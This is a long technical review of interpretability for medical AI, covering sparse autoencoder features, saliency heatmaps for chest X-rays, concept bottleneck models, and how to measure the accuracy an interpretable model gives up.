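Features for rare conditions are the hardest to build and label because the text contains few examples of them. A condition mentioned once per million tokens appears only about 49 times in 49 million. O'Neill and colleagues scored labels only for features with at least 250 example excerpts. Their text makes about 190,000 excerpts of 256 tokens, so the test left out any feature active in fewer than about one excerpt in 770, which would exclude many uncommon diseases. One remedy that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe is to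 sample more of the text that contains rare concepts, although this changes which patterns the autoencoder is trained to favour.

If too many features are active at once, the labels become vague and a single feature may be active on a large share of all tokens. Good reconstruction can hide this problem, because allowing more active features generally improves reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data made from 128 known features. An autoencoder limited to 20 active features recovered 98.4% of the known features, but one limited to 50 recovered only 23.4%. These results don't establish a limit for Gemma, because 50 out of 128 is hardly sparse and activations in a real language model are far more complicated. The experiment does show why a comparison of two autoencoders should hold the number of active features fixed.

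High reconstruction error makes negative findings hard to interpret, because the missing information may be in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to capture. In the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the error was 34% for Qwen3-8B and 14% for Gemma 3. Medical features were steadier than random ones by only 0.07 in Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.22 to 0.34 in the Gemma models. They attribute the smaller difference to Qwen's poorer reconstruction, which is plausible, but Qwen may also represent the cases differently. Training the same probe on the original activations and on the reconstructions could help distinguish these explanations. If the probe's AUROC for emergencies falls sharply on the reconstructions, the autoencoder has lost the information.

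A percentage error is also hard to interpret without its definition. The error and the activations are lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as an arrow with a length. A 34% error can mean that the error is 34% as long as the activations, which is about 12% of their squared length. It can also mean that the error is 34% of their squared length, which makes it about 58% as long.

Features can also differ from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose, cited by O'Neill and colleagues, trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different random starting values and got substantially different sets of features. To check for this, a team can train a second autoencoder from new random starting values and pair each feature with the one in the other run whose direction is most similar. A feature with no close partner may be specific to one run. If a feature for falls appeared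 in only one run out of five, the model may well still carry information about falls, but this result wouldn't justify claiming that the model has a separate unit for them. A team that can't train a second autoencoder, or is using a published one, can at least repeat the analysis with a published autoencoder of a different size.

### How far to trust the features

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature could appear in every run and still have the wrong label. For instance, a feature for a hospital's note template would probably appear every time.

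They also cite a more worrying result from autoencoders trained on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In several settings, the features scored about as well on overall interpretability measures as features from trained models. Text has a lot of structure, and some of it survives in the activations of an untrained network. An autoencoder can find a feature for the word "often", for example, even if the model has learned very little. A team with a list of well-scored clinical features should therefore run the same procedure on a copy of its model with randomised weights and see which kinds of feature disappear. The kinds that remain are poor evidence of what the model learned about medicine.

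Lamsiyah and colleagues advise hospitals that already know what they want to detect, such as whether a note describes an emergency, to start with a well-tuned probe on the original activations. A probe takes less compute and needs no feature labels. They consider an autoencoder more worthwhile for exploring, or for investigating many questions with the same set of features. Ahsan and Wallace could have used a probe to show that Gemma's activations encode a patient's race, but not to discover that a single feature links race with cocaine use.

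## Reading medical imaging models

A team that wants to explain an image model usually starts with a heatmap. According to the systematic review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, studies of explainability far outnumber those of fairness, privacy or uncertainty. Many of the explainability studies use Grad-CAM because its heatmaps are easy to visualise.

### Computing a heatmap

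The simplest gradient map colours each pixel by the size of its gradient, which software finds by working backwards through the network from the fluid score $s$:

$$M_p = \left| \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_p} \right|$$

Here $x_p$ is the brightness of pixel $p$. If a model had only two pixels and its score were $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$, the map's values would be 3 and 0.5. In a real network, the gradient can be close to zero where the score has levelled off. Once the corner of the lung is white enough, making it whiter barely changes the score, even though the corner produced that score. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a black image, brightening it in steps up to the actual film, and adding up the gradients along the way.

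Grad-CAM works with the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids. Each grid records where in the film some pattern appears. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over grid $k$ to get a weight $\alpha_k$, then adds up the weighted grids:

$$M_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_{k,c}\Big)$$

$A_{k,c}$ is the value of grid $k$ in cell $c$, and ReLU sets the cells that count against fluid to zero. Software then stretches the result over the film. The map is coarse because a typical grid for a film of 224 by 224 pixels is only 7 by 7, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels. In one of the datasets used in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026), the average pneumothorax (air around the lung) covers only 709 pixels.

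Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that, for some common networks, a Grad-CAM map also adds no independent evidence about the answer. DenseNet-121, for example, computes its score by averaging each grid and adding up the weighted averages. Adding up the weighted grids first and then averaging gives the same number, so the score is the average of the map before ReLU, apart from a constant and a change of scale. A bright map can't confirm a high score because it only shows how that score is distributed across the film.

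### Scrambling the weights

A model with random weights has learned nothing about X-rays, so its heatmaps should look nothing like a trained model's. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) turned this into a test by replacing a network's weights with random ones, in one version layer by layer, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that hardly changes can't help anyone find a fault in what the model learned.

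In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran the test on eight heatmap methods, using two public sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax and one for pneumonia. They measured how much the maps of two different X-rays usually differ, and a method passed if scrambling the model's weights changed an X-ray's map at least that much. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and a combination of the two passed on both.

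That contradicts earlier work. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues, who proposed the test, had found that guided backpropagation and the combined method do not depend on the weights. The results probably disagree because the outcome depends on the images, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed. That study used composite images in which only one object determined the label, so the researchers knew what a correct map would mark. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images. A method's result on photographs therefore may not hold for X-rays, so a team should run the test on its own model and films.

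### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' marks

Arun and colleagues also compared the maps with outlines and boxes around the disease. They treated every pixel as a separate case and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Unlike AUROC, this measure does not increase when a map correctly leaves the large disease-free part of the film unmarked.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
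| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| One average mask, used for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The second row counts most against the heatmaps. The researchers averaged all the outlines in their training and validation data into one mask and used it for every patient. On pneumonia, XRAI was the only heatmap method that beat this mask, but it had failed the scrambling test on both datasets. XRAI scores whole regions of an image instead of single pixels, so its maps probably depend a good deal on edges in the X-ray that are there regardless of the model's weights.

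The maps weren't stable either. When the team trained the same network twice on the pneumothorax films, the similarity between the two networks' maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 depending on the method, where 1 means identical. For two networks trained to outline the disease, the similarity was 0.98. Every heatmap method failed at least one of the tests, and Arun and colleagues recommend training a model specifically to locate a disease instead.

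In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven methods with radiologists on ten conditions, including lung lesions and fluid. Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven consistently did worse than the radiologists. The gap for Grad-CAM was widest on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

Newer models have not closed the gap. Chapagai and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on 520 findings from Stanford that radiologists had also located, counting a hit when the brightest point of the map fell inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM scored 57.5% on DenseNet-121 and 38.1% on a vision transformer, a more recent design, while the radiologists scored 88.8%. The maps of both models passed the scrambling test, so they depended on what the models had learned. Results varied widely by finding. DenseNet-121's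 maps hit 5.3% of pleural thickening cases in films from Hanoi and 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the hospital whose films it was trained on, though the heart is an easy target because it is large and always in about the same place.

Other kinds of scan give similar results. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), which covers brain tumours on MRI, the best combination of model and method had a hit rate of 25.5%. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* describes a radiologist's blinded review of 150 Grad-CAM maps for a conventional network on three-dimensional scans. Only 37 of the maps marked the right slice, and none marked the core of the lesion. Larger models' maps were no better placed in most comparisons by Cedro and Chlebus, who tested 11 models, from about 7 million to 303 million parameters, with five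 heatmap methods.

When a map marks an area outside the disease, it may be misrepresenting the model, or it may correctly show that the model relies on something else. Comparing the map with a radiologist's outline can't settle which is true. Cedro and Chlebus found models that predicted well although their maps hardly overlapped with the annotated regions, and those models might have been using a shortcut. To find out, a developer would have to cover the marked region, run the model again and see whether the score changes.

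### Whether a heatmap exposes a wrong answer

Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the model was more confident. This raised the hope that doctors could treat an oddly placed heatmap as a sign that the model's answer was wrong.

Chapagai and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 decisions per model, using films from the training hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. A warning would have been useful, because between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms. For each map, they calculated what they call enrichment, the share of the map's total intensity inside the chest divided by the share of the film the chest occupies. If the chest fills half the film and contains 80% of the intensity, enrichment is 1.6.

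For DenseNet-121, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false flags. At the training hospital, enrichment had an AUROC of 0.484 for distinguishing correct flags from false ones, slightly worse than guessing. The model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold, had an AUROC of 0.646.

In Hanoi, enrichment carried some information (0.618), but confidence carried more (0.685). Combining the two worsened the results. At the training hospital, predictions whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the combined detector learned to treat such maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi, those predictions were less likely to be wrong. Of DenseNet-121's flags in Hanoi, 56.6% were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it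 to 50.3%.

Enrichment is a crude measure, since a map for fluid that highlights the heart would still score well. Checking whether a map for fluid marks the bottom corner of the lung might work better. But a hospital that wants a warning of likely errors can already use the model's confidence, which is a better signal and requires no extra work.

### Sparse autoencoders for images

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, and a sparse autoencoder is an attempt to identify the features the model represents internally. Imaging has two advantages over clinical notes for this work. Radiologists have already marked findings on thousands of public films, and researchers can use anatomy to test the name they propose for a feature. For example, a feature for fluid on the right side should become inactive when someone mirrors a film that shows fluid only on that side.

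The disadvantage is that image features are harder to name. When a language model feature is active on "aortic valve replacement", a reader can take a name from the excerpt. For an image feature, someone has to look at the films that activate it and work out what they have in common. Looking at 20 films for each of 16,000 features, at ten seconds a film, would take a radiologist about 900 hours.

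Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, got around this by using the reports that radiologists had already written. Their system, SAE-Rad, drafts a report from an autoencoder's features:

1. An existing image model turns each chest X-ray into a list of 768 numbers.
2. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list using 49,152 features, of which about 14 are active on an average film.
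3. For each feature, the team collects the radiologists' reports for the ten films on which it is most active. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads them and describes what they have in common.
4. For a new film, the team gives Claude the descriptions of all the active features, with a score for how active each one is, and Claude writes the findings as a paragraph.

The naming step can give a feature a label that includes findings the feature doesn't respond to. In Abdulaal and colleagues' example, eight of the ten reports mention an enlarged heart (Claude counted seven) and five mention an abnormal aorta. Claude named the feature "enlarged cardiac silhouette (cardiomegaly) in conjunction with thoracic aortic abnormalities". Its instructions had asked for a description as fine-grained as possible, joined with "and" if necessary. If the feature responds only to enlarged hearts, any patient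 with an enlarged heart and a normal aorta could be reported as having an abnormal aorta.

Claude also receives the reason for the examination and, where they exist, the patient's earlier reports. In a test on 60 films, SAE-Rad's reports supported 28% of the radiologist's statements without either, 32% with the reason for the examination, and 40% with both. So a sentence in the draft may come from the film, an earlier report, or Claude's own deduction. Abdulaal and colleagues call the system "verifiably faithful" to the image model, which is too strong for a draft written this way. They mention that one could instead join the feature descriptions without a language model. The result would read badly, but a doctor could trace every sentence to a feature.

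On the MIMIC test films, SAE-Rad scored 37.2 on a measure of factual agreement with radiologists' reports. CheXagent, a much larger open model, scored 36.9, and Microsoft's MAIRA-2 scored 50.4. One radiologist, listed as ST3 (a trainee grade in Britain), also reviewed the systems' reports for ten films. They changed or deleted 45 of SAE-Rad's 59 sentences and judged three of those errors clinically significant, compared with eight for CheXagent. Ten films are far too few to establish a difference, but the result is encouraging for a system that cost an estimated $3.25 to train.

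To check the features themselves, the team edited images. They trained an image generator to draw a chest X-ray from the list of 768 numbers. They then took a real film, set one feature to a high value, converted the features back into a list, and had the generator draw the result. They repeated this with the same feature set to zero. The difference between the two pictures should show what the feature stands for. Changing a pacemaker feature made a pacemaker appear or disappear, and changing an enlarged-heart feature made the heart grow or shrink.

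This is better evidence than a list of films, because it involves an intervention and anyone who can read an X-ray can judge the result. However, Abdulaal and colleagues show it for only two hand-picked features. The generator also learned from real patients, so it might draw findings that usually occur together even if the feature stands for only one of them.

### Features of a report-writing model

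MAIRA-2 combines an image model with a language model of 7 billion parameters. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on MAIRA-2's middle layer. They published scores for almost all of these features, whereas most studies score only a selection.

A language model, GPT-4o, named each feature from 50 examples, then was tested on whether it could use the name to detect the feature in up to 200 new ones. Only 288 features (1.8%) had an $F_1$ above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. A name that fit every example would score 0.67. The names tended to be vague, with recall consistently higher than precision. One possible cause is that the team allowed 256 features to be active at a time, which improved reconstruction. The team also found that it had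 put the autoencoder's nested groups of features in reverse order, which seems to have made the features slightly less interpretable.

The well-scored features include ones for a tortuous or calcified aorta, fluid around the lung, surgical clips, and the placement or removal of chest tubes. Some are more specific than the entries in standard lists of X-ray findings. Others concern how radiologists write, such as one for the word "however" and one for notes that someone reported a finding by telephone.

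Bouzid and colleagues then steered the model with 67 features, chosen to give steering the best chance of working. They added ten times a feature's direction to the activations at every token and had GPT-4o compare the reports written with and without steering for 7,906 examinations. For the best feature, just 11.3% of reports changed only in the intended way. About 35% did not change at all, and unintended changes were more common than intended ones. Steering with the telephone feature, for instance, added a pneumothorax and fluid on the left side to one patient's report.

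The experiment measured whether the text moved towards the concept, not whether the new report matched the film, so even a success is no improvement for the patient. When the fluid feature worked, a report that had ruled out fluid, correctly or not, now described a small amount of it on the left.

### Pathology slides

Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue under a microscope, and image models for this work learn from scanned slides. Le and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to one such model in 2024. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) reports that Le and colleagues found features for specific cell types, and that these features were also more robust to confounding factors. Bouzid and colleagues describe the validation as qualitative, meaning that people judged whether examples fitted.

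Robustness matters in pathology because the same tissue can look different on another scanner. *EXPOSE* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to look for representations of slides that are explainable and stable across such changes. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) studied medical images more generally in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. They had a language model name the autoencoders' features, then used the names to retrieve images that match a clinical phrase. They also report that as few as ten features preserve much of a model's performance.

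### When one medical model names another's features

Renzulli and colleagues studied MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. Their autoencoder, MedSAE, rewrites MedCLIP's 512 numbers as 8,192 features. They used two measures to test whether the features were easier to interpret than the original numbers.

The first measure doesn't need names. For feature $i$, they calculated its correlation $\rho_{ij}$ with each finding $j$ in a set of labelled films, turned the correlations into shares, and computed the entropy:

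$$p_{ij} = \frac{|\rho_{ij}|}{\sum_k |\rho_{ik}|}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{ij} \log_2 p_{ij}$$

A feature that correlates with a single finding has an entropy of 0, and one that correlates equally with all 14 has an entropy of 3.8. The average was 2.25 for MedSAE and 2.38 for the original numbers, a small improvement equivalent to going from 5.2 equally correlated findings to 4.8. The researchers had also picked the version of MedSAE with the best entropy on these same films. Because the formula uses only each finding's share of the total correlation, a feature with a tiny correlation to one finding and none to the others would get a perfect score.

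For the other measure, MedGemma named what the films that activated a feature had in common, then took a detection test on a mixture of films that did and did not activate it. MedSAE produced 21 different names with an accuracy above 70%, and the original numbers produced two. But MedSAE has 16 times as many units. If the researchers tested all of them, the 21 names correspond to about 0.26% of its features and the two to 0.39% of the original numbers, although the 21 exclude repeated names.

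The larger problem is that MedGemma both names the features and tests the names. Suppose it can't tell a collapsed lobe from fluid, and it gives the name "pleural effusion" to a feature that responds only to collapsed lobes. In the test, it will mistake films with collapsed lobes for effusions and pick them, so the wrong name will get an excellent score. The score shows that the feature responds to something MedGemma can recognise again, but not that a radiologist would use the same word for it. This is a particular concern with MedGemma because the 27B version often gave the same answers when Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a grey image.

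The three chest X-ray studies handle naming differently:

| Study | Who names the features | What the namer receives | Check on the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulaal and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Radiologists' reports for ten films | Edited images, for two features |
| Bouzid and colleagues | GPT-4o | Text only | GPT-4o, on new text |
| Renzulli and colleagues | MedGemma | The films | MedGemma, on new films |

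Bouzid and colleagues withheld the images from GPT-4o because other researchers had questioned how well it reads X-rays. This avoids misread X-rays, but GPT-4o named the features, scored the names and judged the steering. Using radiologists' reports, as SAE-Rad does, brings in human observation but misses anything radiologists don't write down. They rarely mention the mark of a portable scanner, so a feature for that mark would probably be named after whatever disease patients scanned that way tend to have.

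Existing annotations can be used to check MedGemma's feature names without relying on MedGemma itself. For a feature it has named "right-sided pleural effusion", a team can use films labelled by several radiologists, such as the 3,000 from Hanoi that Chapagai and colleagues used, to measure how well the feature's activity separates films with right-sided fluid from films without it. The films without it should include some that show collapsed lobes, raised diaphragms or fluid only on the left. For findings that no dataset labels, a radiologist can name a sample of features without seeing MedGemma's names. At 20 films per feature and ten seconds per film, 50 features would take under three hours.

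## Measuring the accuracy an interpretable model gives up

Heatmaps and sparse autoencoders help people study trained models. A developer can instead train a model that people can read directly. This often causes no noticeable loss of accuracy on tables of patient measurements. The loss can be larger on images, and it may not be visible in the usual summary figures.

### The case for readable models

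Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people making such decisions should use models that are interpretable by construction. She argues that a separate explanation of a black box (a model too complicated or secret for people to follow) can't match the model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

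She also calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth". She finds that neural networks often do no better than much simpler models on structured data, such as columns for age and blood pressure. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest, uses more than 130 inputs, but three rules based only on age and past crimes are as accurate.

In a project on electrical failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The team improved performance more by reading its models to find and correct errors in the data. A comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out this benefit, so it can overstate how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up.

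Rudin is more cautious about images. She writes that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. She also allows that some high-stakes decisions might need a black box, although she had never come across such a decision.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes an American project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight. But a program that learned readable rules from the project's data produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

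The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admissions would have sent home people who badly needed treatment.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to repair it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive care. So they chose logistic regression and accepted the lower accuracy.

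Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues tried a better readable model on 14,199 patients from that project. It adds up a separate curve for each input and a small grid for certain pairs of inputs:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted risk of death, and $f_j$ might be the curve for age. The pneumonia model used 46 inputs and 10 pairs of inputs, so a developer could look through all 56 plots. The AUROCs below also cover a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

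| Model | Readable | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves only | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but the older networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset. That margin would put them at roughly 0.86, level with the best interpretable model.

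Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. An expert can set such a curve to zero or redraw it. But a model that rates asthma patients as high-risk will look less accurate when measured by AUROC, because the asthma patients in the test records had also received intensive care and survived. Some of the accuracy that an interpretable model gives up may therefore come from patterns that no hospital should act on.

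A sepsis alert also relies largely on measurements, so a hospital could reasonably ask the vendor how this kind of model performs on the same records.

### Why images and free text are harder

Fitting a separate curve to each input is useful only if each input means something by itself. A 224-by-224-pixel chest X-ray has 50,176 inputs, and the same pixel may show rib in one patient and lung in the next. Words are somewhat better inputs, but "effusion" appears both in notes that report an effusion and in notes that contain "no effusion."

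The developer therefore needs a network that first turns the image or text into concepts people can name, and this step can lose information. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that restricting a model to named concepts often makes it less accurate than an ordinary network. Some language models, such as Steerling-8B, also have a concept layer, but the medical results below all come from images.

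### Training a concept bottleneck model

In a concept bottleneck model, one part, $g$, computes the concept scores $\hat{c} = g(x)$ from the image $x$, and a second part, $f$, computes the answer $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$ from those scores. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent:** Train $g$ to predict the concept labels, and separately train $f$ to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
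- **Sequential:** Train $g$ first, then train $f$ on the scores that $g$ produces, so that $f$ can adapt to its usual mistakes.
- **Joint:** Train both parts together by minimising

$$L = L_y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_c\big(g_j(x), c_j\big)$$

The first term is the error in the answer and the second is the error in the concepts. With a small $\lambda$, the model can predict the concepts less accurately if that improves its answers.

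The medical test used 36,369 knee X-rays, graded from 0 to 3 for the severity of arthritis. The ten concepts included bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. An ordinary network had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.441 grades, the independent model 0.435, and the other two 0.418. The sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data.

The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy here, but it did when Koh and colleagues trained models to identify 200 species of bird from 112 concepts. The ordinary network got 17.5% of the birds wrong, the joint model 19.9% and the sequential model 24.3%. Knees are probably an unusually easy case, because radiologists grade them using those same ten concepts, and few diagnoses have such a complete list.

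### Correcting a concept

Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the values that radiologists had recorded, then recomputing the answer with $f$. Correcting two concepts reduced the error on knees from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, the independent model did best because its second part had been trained on true concept values. But a joint model with $\lambda$ set to 0.01 became slightly worse when given the true concepts, because its concept scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after well.

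Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, studied corrections in breast ultrasound, using expert labels for six kinds of descriptor, such as the margin and orientation of a lump. They separated the harm $H$ that corrections do when they make a prediction worse from the gain $G$ when they improve it:

$$\text{error after} = \text{error before} + H - G$$

Lai and colleagues then compared two ways of training a model to accept corrections. One minimised the average error over the possible corrections of an image, and the other minimised the worst error. In all 21 comparisons, training for the worst case reduced the harm but reduced the gain by more. For example, if harm falls from 0.05 to 0.02 while gain falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the benefit of correcting drops from 0.15 to 0.08, but someone who looked only at harm would prefer the model trained for the worst case. They gave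 both models the same starting predictions, so the result concerns how the models respond to corrections, not which one a hospital should choose.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) shows cases from ovarian ultrasound and chest X-rays in which adjusting a concept corrected a wrong answer. A hospital can't learn from individual successes how often the same adjustment does harm.

Simulations of concept editing assume that someone always supplies the concept's true value. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, had 705 people judge either emails or photographs of sparrows. The model was right on eight of every ten items. On sparrows, people were 73% accurate unaided, 79% with the model's answer alone, and 83% with concepts they could edit, though the last two figures did not differ significantly. About a third of those who could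 edit the concepts never did. Excluding those people, accuracy with editable concepts was 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone, but the people who chose to edit may have been more careful. On emails, where the concepts were vaguer, editing made no difference.

Evidence from doctors is more limited. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which seven radiologists used interactive concept explanations for prostate MRI, with positive results for understanding, trust and scoring accuracy.

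### Information that leaks around the concepts

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it names, which is called leakage. For example, a chest X-ray model might give the concept "filled-in corner" a score of 0.90 on ordinary films and 0.97 on films with a portable scanner's mark. Both scores mean "yes" to a radiologist, but the second part of the model can use the difference. If the radiologist overwrites the score with 1, the extra information is lost, and the model's answer may change for a reason unrelated to the corner.

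Incomplete lists of concepts encourage leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. In training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for grade, in which case a clinician can't safely correct the grade.

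Rounding every score to 0 or 1 and training the two parts independently prevents this. But *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found, on photographs of birds and animals, that models with such yes-or-no concepts were far less accurate before any concepts were corrected and improved slowly when only a few were. Some developers instead add unnamed units that bypass the concepts, which recovers accuracy but makes part of the answer uninterpretable again.

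High accuracy doesn't reveal leakage, so a developer has to test for it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and a model without any bypass reaches 86%, the other six points come from leaked information.

### Recent results on cancer images

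In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) trained bottleneck models for breast masses and calcifications on mammograms and for lung nodules on CT. Concept labels are expensive, so they gave the models labels for few patients or none. Their improved version also used the known frequency of each concept in benign and malignant cases. The table shows averages over runs with concept labels for 0, 5, 10 and 20% of patients.

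| | Standard: diagnosis AUROC | Standard: concept AUROC | Improved: diagnosis AUROC | Improved: concept AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masses | 0.819 | 0.585 | 0.825 | 0.716 |
| Calcifications | 0.763 | 0.615 | 0.758 | 0.757 |
| Lung nodules | 0.672 | 0.547 | 0.773 | 0.629 |

Even with its bottleneck, the improved model diagnosed about as accurately as an ordinary network. But on both kinds of breast lesion, the standard model diagnosed just as well, even though its concept scores were not much better than guesses. Those scores must have carried information about cancer that their names didn't describe. This is expected in the runs without concept labels, where nothing tied the scores to their names. A hospital comparing two such models should therefore ask for the accuracy of every concept as well as the diagnosis.

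With labels for 10% of patients, replacing wrong concepts with true ones raised the diagnosis AUROC by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for nodules. The gain for nodules is probably inflated, because radiologists' ratings supplied most of the concepts and also determined which nodules were labeled "malignant", meaning likely to be cancer. Correcting the concepts therefore gives the model part of the opinion it is supposed to predict.

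*Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* reports an $F_1$ of 93.79% for polyps seen through an endoscope. Setting any single concept to zero changed the score by less than one percentage point. The paper compares this with how endoscopists weigh many features together. It also suggests that a doctor who corrects one concept will rarely change the model's answer.

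Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, tie each concept to a part of the image so that a doctor can check where it came from. They report accuracy comparable to that of standard bottleneck models. This comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy the model gives up relative to an ordinary network, which a hospital choosing between the two needs to know.

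### What ten sparse features keep

A developer can also keep the trained network and replace its activations with a few sparse autoencoder features. Wesp and colleagues tried this on 909,873 CT and MRI slices from 1,844 scans, with two image networks: BiomedParse, which is medical, and DINOv3, which is general-purpose. Their best-known figures are all for BiomedParse and measure different things:

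| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| R² of up to 0.941 | Share of the variance in the network's activations that the autoencoder reconstructs |
| 87.8% of performance with ten features | AUROC on anatomical classification tasks, relative to the network's full 1,536 numbers |
| 97.7% of retrieval quality with five features | How similar the retrieved images are to the query image, judged by the network's own activations |

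A high R² doesn't guarantee useful features. Autoencoders trained on a network with random weights reached an R² of up to 0.915, but their AUROC on the anatomy tasks was at most 0.651. DINOv3 had a lower R² than BiomedParse but a slightly higher AUROC.

The second figure is a ratio of two AUROCs. The full activations scored 0.907, so ten features scored about 0.80. Random guessing scores 0.5, which would count as 55% of the full performance on this scale. Ten features kept about 73% of the network's advantage over random guessing. For DINOv3, they kept about 61%.

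The retrieval figure compares average similarities of 0.954 and 0.976 over 1,000 query images. A single feature already gave 0.93, so this measure is unlikely to produce a low score. No radiologist judged whether the retrieved images were alike.

The dataset excludes pathological cases, so none of these figures shows how many tumours a doctor would miss by relying on ten features.

### Counting the loss in patients

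A hospital can't tell from a small difference in AUROC how many patients it will miss. Suppose it screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease, and both models correctly clear 90% of the healthy people.

| | Original model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 85% |
| Sick people caught | 90 | 85 |
| Sick people missed | 10 | 15 |
| Healthy people flagged | 990 | 990 |

The interpretable model misses five more people, a 50% increase. To measure this difference before choosing a model, a team should train both on the same images, set their thresholds in advance, and test them on the same patients from another hospital.

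The test also needs enough sick patients. Suppose that, of the 100 here, the original model alone catches 10 and the readable model alone catches 5. A coin tossed 15 times gives a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. With 400 sick patients, the same rates would give a split of 40 to 20, and chance would produce one at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. Finding 400 cases would require screening 40,000 people, so most teams would have to collect known cases instead. Ma and Gilhuijs had 213 nodules in their test set, including benign ones, which is too few to rule out a loss of this size.

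To make up for the lost accuracy by inspecting concept scores, doctors would have to find five of the 15 people the interpretable model misses. They would find none by checking only the people it flags, because the missed patients are among the 8,925 people it cleared. Checking the scores of everyone it cleared would take 74 hours at 30 seconds each.

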